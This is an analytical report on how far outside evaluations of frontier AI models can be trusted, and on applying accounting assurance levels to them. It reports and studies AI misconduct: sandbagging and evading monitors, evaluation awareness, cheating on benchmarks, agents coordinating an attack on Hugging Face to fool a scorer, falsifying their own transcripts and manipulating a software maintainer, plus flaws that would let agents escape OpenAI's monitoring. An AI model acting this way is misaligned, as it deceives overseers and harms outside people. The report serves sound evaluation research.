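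The problem is worse if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without alerting the monitors OpenAI had built to detect it. OpenAI wrote of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it", in a passage quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI. The test shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. However, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks.

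Unrepresentative scenarios also lower detection, and a small change in wording can have a large effect. In its cybersecurity test, AISI at first didn't specify whether the internet was off limits. When it ruled out internet use more explicitly, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. An evaluator who had run only the stricter version 300 times would have had about a 30% chance of finding no attacks.

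Astra's results on two of OpenAI's own tests also differ sharply. In one, Astra never tried to get round Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that blocks commands it classifies as unsafe. In a similar test, Astra tried to get round barriers such as access-denied errors in 19% of runs. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran both tests without its usual safeguards. Still, someone who saw only the Auto-review result could easily have concluded that Astra respects restrictions in general.

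Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo found it in the written reasoning of 41.1% of Astra's runs at the model's second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra showed it in 50.6% of runs. In June 2026 Anthropic also reported significantly more evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

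Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence that it can. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. But the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated evaluation, but then carried out the instruction.

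Vishwarupe and colleagues describe better evidence of cause and effect from OpenAI and Apollo. When researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert behaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, it decreased. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the safety limit is 10%. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, far above the limit.

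An evaluator cannot find this problem by running a test more times. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. Model A always shows a behaviour in test-like settings and never elsewhere, while model B shows it half the time everywhere. If the evaluator averages results equally across both kinds of setting, each model scores 50%. The evaluator can tell them apart only by comparing the two settings directly, which is impossible for some tasks because they exist only as tests.

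Evaluators can discard runs in which the model mentions a test, as the Beam developers do. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found patterns consistent with recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a different Anthropic evaluation, a model voiced this recognition in only about 9% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so their ratio means little, but they suggest that discarding only the runs in which the model mentions a test would leave many affected runs in the sample.

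### What developers claim, and what critics dispute

Developers acknowledge many of these limits in their own documents. One of OpenAI's tests was a honeypot, a planted target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Astra never attacked it, but OpenAI writes that this result doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits on 9 September, six days after the launch, so the card's first readers saw a less complete account.

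Outside evaluators were at least as cautious about their own work. Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it found "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the test was short and evaluation awareness was high. AISI considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than what it can do.

In a separate account of an internal model designed to work alone for long periods, OpenAI describes unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Staff noticed the behaviour during limited, monitored use, paused access and wrote new tests. OpenAI concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and that developers should follow tests with a limited, reversible release. This approach works well for faults that appear gradually and do little damage at first, but it is less helpful if the first failure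 could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's public claims are mostly comparative. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. Its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model appears to be the best-aligned Anthropic had released, but that it sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic has also cited its pre-deployment audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company, and later began to investigate whether those audits would expose a model that was trying to.

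Critics want less confident verdicts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises Anthropic's card for its honesty but argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also notes that most of the AI models that judged Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, goes further and rejects the evidence that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

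The second post is too dismissive of the honeypot result. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, so the test can catch this fault in at least one model. Astra reasoned about how it was being graded more often in this test than in simulated everyday use, but OpenAI found that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was impossible. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, and 57% fewer after excluding cases in which either model voiced awareness of a test.

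These results are good evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol in settings like these. They are much weaker evidence that Astra would behave well in untested settings, or that it has no fault it can hide. Sol's failures show that the honeypot can catch a model that makes little effort to look safe, but not how often it would catch one that tries to.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

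Researchers can measure detection by deliberately training faults into models and seeing whether auditors find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest test described here, used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make 10 guesses at the end of each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was correct.

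The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another AI model to generate varied openings for the target to continue. On the hardest group of models to audit, its success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a real audit had no false alarms and the probability of a fault was 5% beforehand, a clean result would lower that probability to 2.2% with a 58.0% detection rate and to 3.9% with a 22.2% detection rate.

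These rates could be too high or too low for a real audit. The agent was told to look for a planted behaviour and had 10 guesses. The faults came from narrow extra training, which may leave traces that a naturally arising fault would not. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, because every model in it had a planted fault.

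Sheshadri and colleagues also found that extra tools can make an audit worse. One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Another gave the agent summaries of earlier automated tests, and the agent then explored less on its own. An evaluator with little time should be wary of adding a tool that nobody has tested on known faults.

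*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models, so auditors could wrongly flag a sound model as well as miss a sandbagging one. One team at AISI prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

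The most useful finding for evaluators was that training on a single correct example from the test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, whereas clever prompting was unreliable. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This hardly matters for a capability test, since the evaluator only wants to know what the model can do. Evaluators should therefore ask, before the test begins, for permission to train the model. The researchers caution that training may bring out the abilities of password-locked models more easily than those of models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

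They also decline to give a detection rate, because one team and ten models across the trial and final games are too few. An evaluator that planted faults to check its own audit would have the same problem. If it caught 6 out of 10, its best estimate of the detection rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%. If the probability of a fault was 5% before the audit, and the audit raises no false alarms, the probability after a clean result would range from about 0.6% to 3.7% across that interval.

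Detection rates also vary with the fault and with how researchers planted it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Three methods of examining the models' internal activity helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find. Models with gender bias revealed less about it when they kept more of the original model's chat quality. A crudely planted fault may therefore make an audit look better at finding faults than it is.

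Few evaluators could plant and test a realistic set of faults in four days. But evaluators could do most of this work before a developer gives them access, by planting faults in an open-weight model and running their usual scenarios and tools on it. During the audit, they could run the same scenarios on an older model with known failures, as OpenAI did with Sol. The detection rates would not transfer exactly to a new model, especially one that is better at recognising tests. But if a suite misses most known faults in an older model, finding nothing in a newer one would be weak evidence that the newer model has no faults.

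## Levels of assurance and the wording of conclusions

Evaluators with sound evidence can still mislead readers by overstating it. Accountants guard against this by using standard wording that depends on how much work they did. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, so someone who spent three days on a model can write the same "found no evidence" of danger as someone who spent three months.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

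The IAASB defines its two levels of assurance by engagement risk. This is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter to its users. Reasonable assurance requires the auditor to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, while limited assurance allows a higher risk if it is still acceptable in the circumstances. Neither level provides certainty, partly because auditors test samples and have to use their judgment.

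If 5% of developers make a materially false claim about their safeguards, auditors who catch 60% of the false claims have an engagement risk of 2%, and those who catch 95% have a risk of 0.25%. The IAASB sets no such figures and doubts that auditors can ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above the minimum worth having to just below reasonable assurance. Readers therefore need a summary of the auditors' work as well as the label "limited".

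In limited assurance work, auditors typically examine fewer items, rely more on questioning staff and test the company's controls less. But they use the same threshold for a material error as in reasonable assurance, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). And if something makes them think the claim may be materially wrong, the IAASB requires them to investigate until they can settle the matter. An AI evaluator who followed this rule and found a suspicious transcript on the last day would have to investigate it before signing.

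Take an invented claim by a developer: "Our released model refuses at least 95% of requests for help with making a biological weapon." With reasonable assurance, an auditor could write:

> In our opinion, the developer's claim is correct in all material respects.

With limited assurance, the auditor would write something like this:

> Based on our work, nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the developer's claim is materially wrong.

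In the positive version of a conclusion, the auditor takes a position on the claim, while in the negative version the auditor reports only that a search found nothing against it. The value of the negative version depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched. If the model refused all of 40 independent test requests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7%. The claim allows a failure rate of only 5%, so the auditor could not give the positive version but might be able to give the negative one. If the model refused all of 300 requests, the bound would fall to about 1%. Sampling error would then no longer rule out the positive version, though the auditor would still need evidence that the requests resembled real ones and that the tested model was the released one.

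The IAASB allows a single report to give separate conclusions on different parts of the subject, each with its own level of assurance. After a four-day test, an evaluator might be able to give reasonable assurance that a named checkpoint achieved a particular score, but only limited assurance about the safeguards. The IAASB also warns that describing information as "in substantial compliance" with criteria may mislead readers, although Illinois law uses a similar finding, "substantially complied".

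### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

Both conclusions above are favourable. An auditor who finds a material error, or who cannot get sufficient appropriate evidence, must modify the conclusion. A qualified conclusion is favourable "except for" a stated matter. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor says that the claim is wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any conclusion. The choice depends on the kind of problem and whether it is pervasive, which broadly means it extends beyond particular aspects of the subject or affects a substantial part of it.

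| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found that the claim is wrong | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get the evidence (a scope limitation) | Qualified | Disclaimer |

If the auditor of the refusal claim could test requests only in English, and other languages are a small part of the model's use, the auditor could qualify the conclusion by excluding those languages. If the auditor could not establish whether the tested checkpoint was the released model, every result would be in doubt, and a disclaimer would be appropriate. If the tests were sound and the released model refused only 70% of the requests, the conclusion would be adverse.

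A lost log, a short deadline and a developer's refusal can all leave the same gap in the evidence, and the cause of such a scope limitation doesn't determine which conclusion the auditor gives. But a refusal also raises doubts about the developer's candour. If the developer imposes a new restriction after limited assurance work has begun, the IAASB suggests that the auditor may need to withdraw.

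Under these rules, missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor can treat such a refusal as a warning sign, but would need evidence that the claim is false before reporting that it is false. A developer might also hope to hide one bad result by withholding so much else that the auditor has to disclaim a conclusion. The IAASB prevents this by requiring an auditor who modifies a conclusion over missing evidence to still describe any material misstatement they know about.

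### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. The AALs are also meant to indicate how much of a company an auditor examined, which accountants' two levels do not cover.

| Level | Time and access | Scope | Assumption about deception | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
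| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. API access to several versions, visible reasoning, safety filters that can be switched off, some internal documents and interviews | One system and the decisions about it | The company's statements are largely true | "We found no dangerous capability with standard tests" | Claims about abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, or about undisclosed systems |
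| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across the company | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release process" | Claims about unsampled systems, or that there is no sophisticated fraud |
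| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to models, training data and relevant communications | All company activities | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Claims that must hold against collusion, or against tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | All activities, hardware and governance | The company may be well resourced and trying hard to cheat | "The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for evasion" | Claims that must hold against entirely new evasion methods or unknown flaws in cryptography |

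The scale is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part they examined but readers draw a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor may examine a company's best-behaved product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so that the tested configuration no longer matches the one in use. Its public interface may be secure while its stored model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. An auditor at AAL-1 can rule out only some of these errors.

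A rapid audit can reach AAL-1 at most, because AAL-2 takes months. Many rapid audits probably fall short of AAL-1. SecureBio's four days and Apollo's three days with Astra were well below the few weeks typical of AAL-1, which also includes a document review and interviews about how the company governs the system. A quick review could still form part of a longer AAL-2 engagement. An auditor who already knew the company's governance and earlier models might need only a short review for each launch. Brundage and colleagues envisage a similar mix of periodic deep assessments and reviews triggered by events.

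They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the state of the art. An outside test in the week before launch would not be enough on its own to meet AAL-2. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment started soon.

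The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 is easy to confuse with the accountants' term. At AAL-1, auditors take a company's statements largely at face value. Under ISAE 3000, written statements are never sufficient evidence on their own, and they cannot replace other evidence the auditor could reasonably expect to get. An AAL-1 audit could therefore fail to meet the IAASB's requirements for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but they include it because it is better evidence than self-assessment.

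The AAL scale also combines how confident the auditor is with how much of the company the conclusion covers, which a reader may want to know separately. A virology score from a short test could be very well supported, yet the test would still rank at the bottom of the scale because it covers so little of the company. Evaluators who use AALs should therefore put the level beside a specific claim, because "AAL-1" on its own would suggest that everything in the report is equally uncertain.

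### A hard case: METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026. METR's access resembled that of an AAL-1 audit. It had the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a version without learned refusals, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol made this hard to measure because it often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and got three very different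 results depending on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence intervals don't resolve the difference, because each is calculated as if one scoring rule were right. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so that choice isn't neutral either. METR concluded that none of the figures was a "robust measurement" of Sol's capabilities.

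For the time horizon, this is in effect a disclaimer. METR did the work, tried the available ways to get a usable result and declined to endorse any of them. The obstacle was how Sol behaved in METR's tests, not a refusal by OpenAI, so it fits the IAASB's category of limitations that arise from the nature of the auditor's work. The problem was also pervasive, since the choice of scoring rule changed the whole estimate.

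But METR still gave its view of the risk. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development, or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this view on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. ISAE 3000 permits substituting other evidence in this way if that evidence is sufficient.

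It is harder to say whether METR's other evidence was sufficient. The scores came from OpenAI, and METR's summary doesn't show that anyone outside the company checked them for accuracy and completeness. A trend drawn from earlier models is also weak evidence about a model that might depart from it. The missing measurement matters most at the upper end, because a safety claim needs a limit on how capable the model could be. Counting cheating as failure can't supply that limit, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. But counting it as success probably credits Sol with abilities it didn't show, and Critical is a very high threshold. METR's judgment may well be right, but it looks more like limited assurance than reasonable assurance.

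Its wording leaves this open. "We do not believe" that a model is dangerous can mean "we believe it is not dangerous", a positive opinion, or "we have no reason to believe it is", a negative one. METR was clearer about OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and wrote that it believed the model was a low-risk incremental improvement for the threats METR considered. For Sol, METR could have given two labelled conclusions: a disclaimer on the time horizon and a limited assurance conclusion on the Critical threshold. It never claimed to follow ISAE 3000, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

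### Do readers notice the difference?

Careful wording is of little use if a customer reads only the words "independently audited". Accountants have worried about this problem for decades. They call it the expectation gap, the difference between what people expect from an audit and what an auditor can reasonably deliver. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, acknowledges that the gap has not closed.

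*The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reviews research on this gap from many countries, mostly surveys. In an American survey by Epstein and Geiger (1994), 47% of investors wanted absolute assurance that financial statements contained no material errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud. Auditors don't offer absolute assurance for either. Quick reports that researchers find gaps over fraud more often than any others. This is a bad sign for AI audits, because an auditor at AAL-1 cannot detect intentional concealment.

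The evidence on limited assurance is more mixed. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, asked MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and experienced auditors how confident they were in a company's report on its water management. Some participants learned that the report had limited assurance, others that it had reasonable assurance. The students noticed the difference and were less confident when assurance was limited, but they were still more confident than the auditors. With reasonable assurance, the gap disappeared.

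The objection is therefore too strong if it means that readers ignore levels of assurance altogether, but it is right that they adjust too little, and the problem appears at the level that rapid audits are most likely to reach. It may be worse for AI, since the participants in the experiment were told the level of assurance, whereas many people who rely on an AI evaluation see only the developer's summary. Companies also have little reason to pay for a higher level of assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite figures for 2023 showing that fewer than 10% of the large American companies in the Russell 1000 index that published sustainability reports chose reasonable assurance.

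One remedy is to explain the difference between assurance levels in the report itself. *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels* describes an experiment in which readers could not tell limited from reasonable assurance without a statement contrasting the two. Better-informed readers could tell them apart when only the limited assurance report contained the statement, as the rules then required, but less informed readers needed it in both reports. AI evaluators could do the same with little extra work by stating in every report what a more thorough audit would have included and how much more confidence it would have given.

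However, longer explanations can create new misunderstandings. Quick describes a 1991 British study in which an expanded audit report changed readers' views but also raised their expectations about matters the report didn't cover. A later British study found that an expanded report narrowed the gap without creating new ones. An Australian study found that new wording removed some misunderstandings and created others. Evaluators should therefore test their standard wording on the people who will use it, such as purchasing officers, before relying on it.

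Education helps somewhat. Nazri Fadzly and Ahmad (2004), in *Audit expectation gap*, gave reading material to investors in Malaysia and found that it corrected some of their misconceptions. Quick also reports that Irish students misunderstood auditing less after taking a course in it, but American students still differed significantly from professional auditors after theirs. Few people who rely on an AI evaluation will take a course first, so education is more realistic for regulators and insurers than for the public.

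Auditing standards and auditors' performance also contribute to the gap. In a 1993 study from New Zealand, also described by Quick, Porter attributed only 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to standards that required too little of auditors, and 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards. The proportions may be quite different for AI, but unreasonable expectations are unlikely to account for a larger share, because AI evaluators have few binding standards to meet. Some readers who seem to misread an evaluator's conclusion may reasonably expect more work to have been done.

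A plain disclaimer may be easier to understand than a graded conclusion. The specialist press reported METR's refusal to endorse a time-horizon figure for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared METR's test to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. R&D World wrote that METR had "walked away from the result". That is a fair description of how METR treated the time horizon, but a reader who took it as METR's whole conclusion would have missed the judgment that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold. Evaluators who disclaim one measurement but still give an opinion on the risk should state both in the same sentence.

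## Four short AI reviews of 2026 and the evidence behind them

In the second half of 2026, outside evaluators carried out two reviews inside OpenAI and agreed on a third, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated an incident in its own testing. Three of these reviews each took one to four weeks. The third OpenAI review, by Apollo Research, is due to take four months and is unfinished, but it has unusually detailed rules about what counts as evidence.

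### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to communicate, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what an outside team learned about the attack.

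On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark contributed to the misbehaviour.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 15 August to address gaps in the data that the team had noted in its drafts. METR published the report on 26 August. It took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

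The extra visits prevented at least one mistake. The team had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the team learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. If the team had published after two days, the report would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

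OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of one agent. In the ranking of evidence, these are raw developer records. METR verified that they covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The three reviewers could not read everything, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". They classified the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run some of the agents in OpenAI's experiments.

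The records show that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete because of unintended faults in the benchmark.

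Some of METR's other figures are less precise. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts (30%), the agent had received work that originated with PHASEONE, but with a sample this small the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%.

METR also found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, that the agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Complete transcripts normally rank high as evidence, but here the agents being investigated could alter them. All the falsified passages that METR noticed were obvious, small tests. METR cannot rule out subtler ones, and its automated search missed several cases that the team knew about.

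METR cautiously infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has completed its task. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the cheat would have worked without the attack.

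Good evidence supports this inference. The agents wrote about fooling the scorer in their reasoning, and the attack grew out of a project with that aim. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. They also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which makes it more likely to be candid.

However, a model's written reasoning does not always fully explain why it acts. The team also could not query the internal model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. With access, investigators could have given that model an impossible task, offered it a choice between the scorer's code and the answers, and observed which it tried to get. METR says it does not know why a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

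OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. Those dates excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. The parties also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

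METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting. METR stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

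The evidence is strong that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack, and their reasoning shows that they knew it was outside their task. They probably did so mainly to fool the scorer, but the evidence for that is weaker. METR did not examine whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, so the investigation is not evidence that it has.

### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood were also testing the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own agents. This pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from each organisation. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether an agent could in principle disable or avoid the monitoring.

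The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. An outsider who can read the code has much better evidence than one who can only send prompts to a model, because the code may reveal weaknesses that the prompts don't trigger.

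METR found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored. It also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to, in principle, get past safety restrictions and do anything their user could do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

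The share of traffic "eligible" for monitoring sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can catch. If misbehaviour were spread evenly across all traffic and the monitor detected 80% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it checks, it would catch between 60% and 75% of the total. It would catch less if agents deliberately misbehaved in unmonitored traffic.

OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The patches may well work, but so far the evidence is OpenAI's own statement. Checking them would probably take much less time than finding the flaws did, since the researchers could start by retrying the same exploits. Those tests would not rule out a new weakness introduced by a patch.

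Researchers who find several weaknesses also learn little about how many remain. Two researchers can estimate the number if they search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds six and the other finds five, with three in common. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, and together they have found eight, so about two remain. In practice the estimate is probably too low, because both researchers will tend to find the easy ones.

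The public cannot make such a calculation because METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. The pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

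The reviewers assessed a version of OpenAI's monitoring system from on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. That version was at least three months old when the summary came out. The public evidence therefore shows at most that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses in July that an agent could in principle have exploited. The summary does not establish that any agent did so, and customers should not treat 75% to 94% as the current coverage.

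### AISI's 122 runs

AISI was investigating its own evaluation. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times, with open internet access and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

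AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed every run, using automated scanning and expert reading, to establish what had happened and whether any other agent had behaved the same way. According to OpenAI, AISI told it about the incident on 3 August. Willison (2026) quoted the technical report on his blog two days later.

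AISI found 19 cases, across 10 of the runs, of an agent going beyond the test and acting against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

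Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval. Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

But the overall figure combines models with very different results. AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions happened in one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have been Mythos 5's.

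| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If it had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model had behaved the same way, about 25 of them would have included unsanctioned actions.

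The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval for all models would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. The dependence may also exaggerate the difference between Mythos 5 and the others.

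These percentages don't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents difficult hacking tasks and removed protections that the public versions have. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI also had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people. In its later simulation, a more explicit ban on internet use almost eliminated Astra's attacks.

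The faulty prompts do not explain every violation, since in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly and still broke the limits. AISI is less sure whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Its analysis of this was unfinished and had mixed results.

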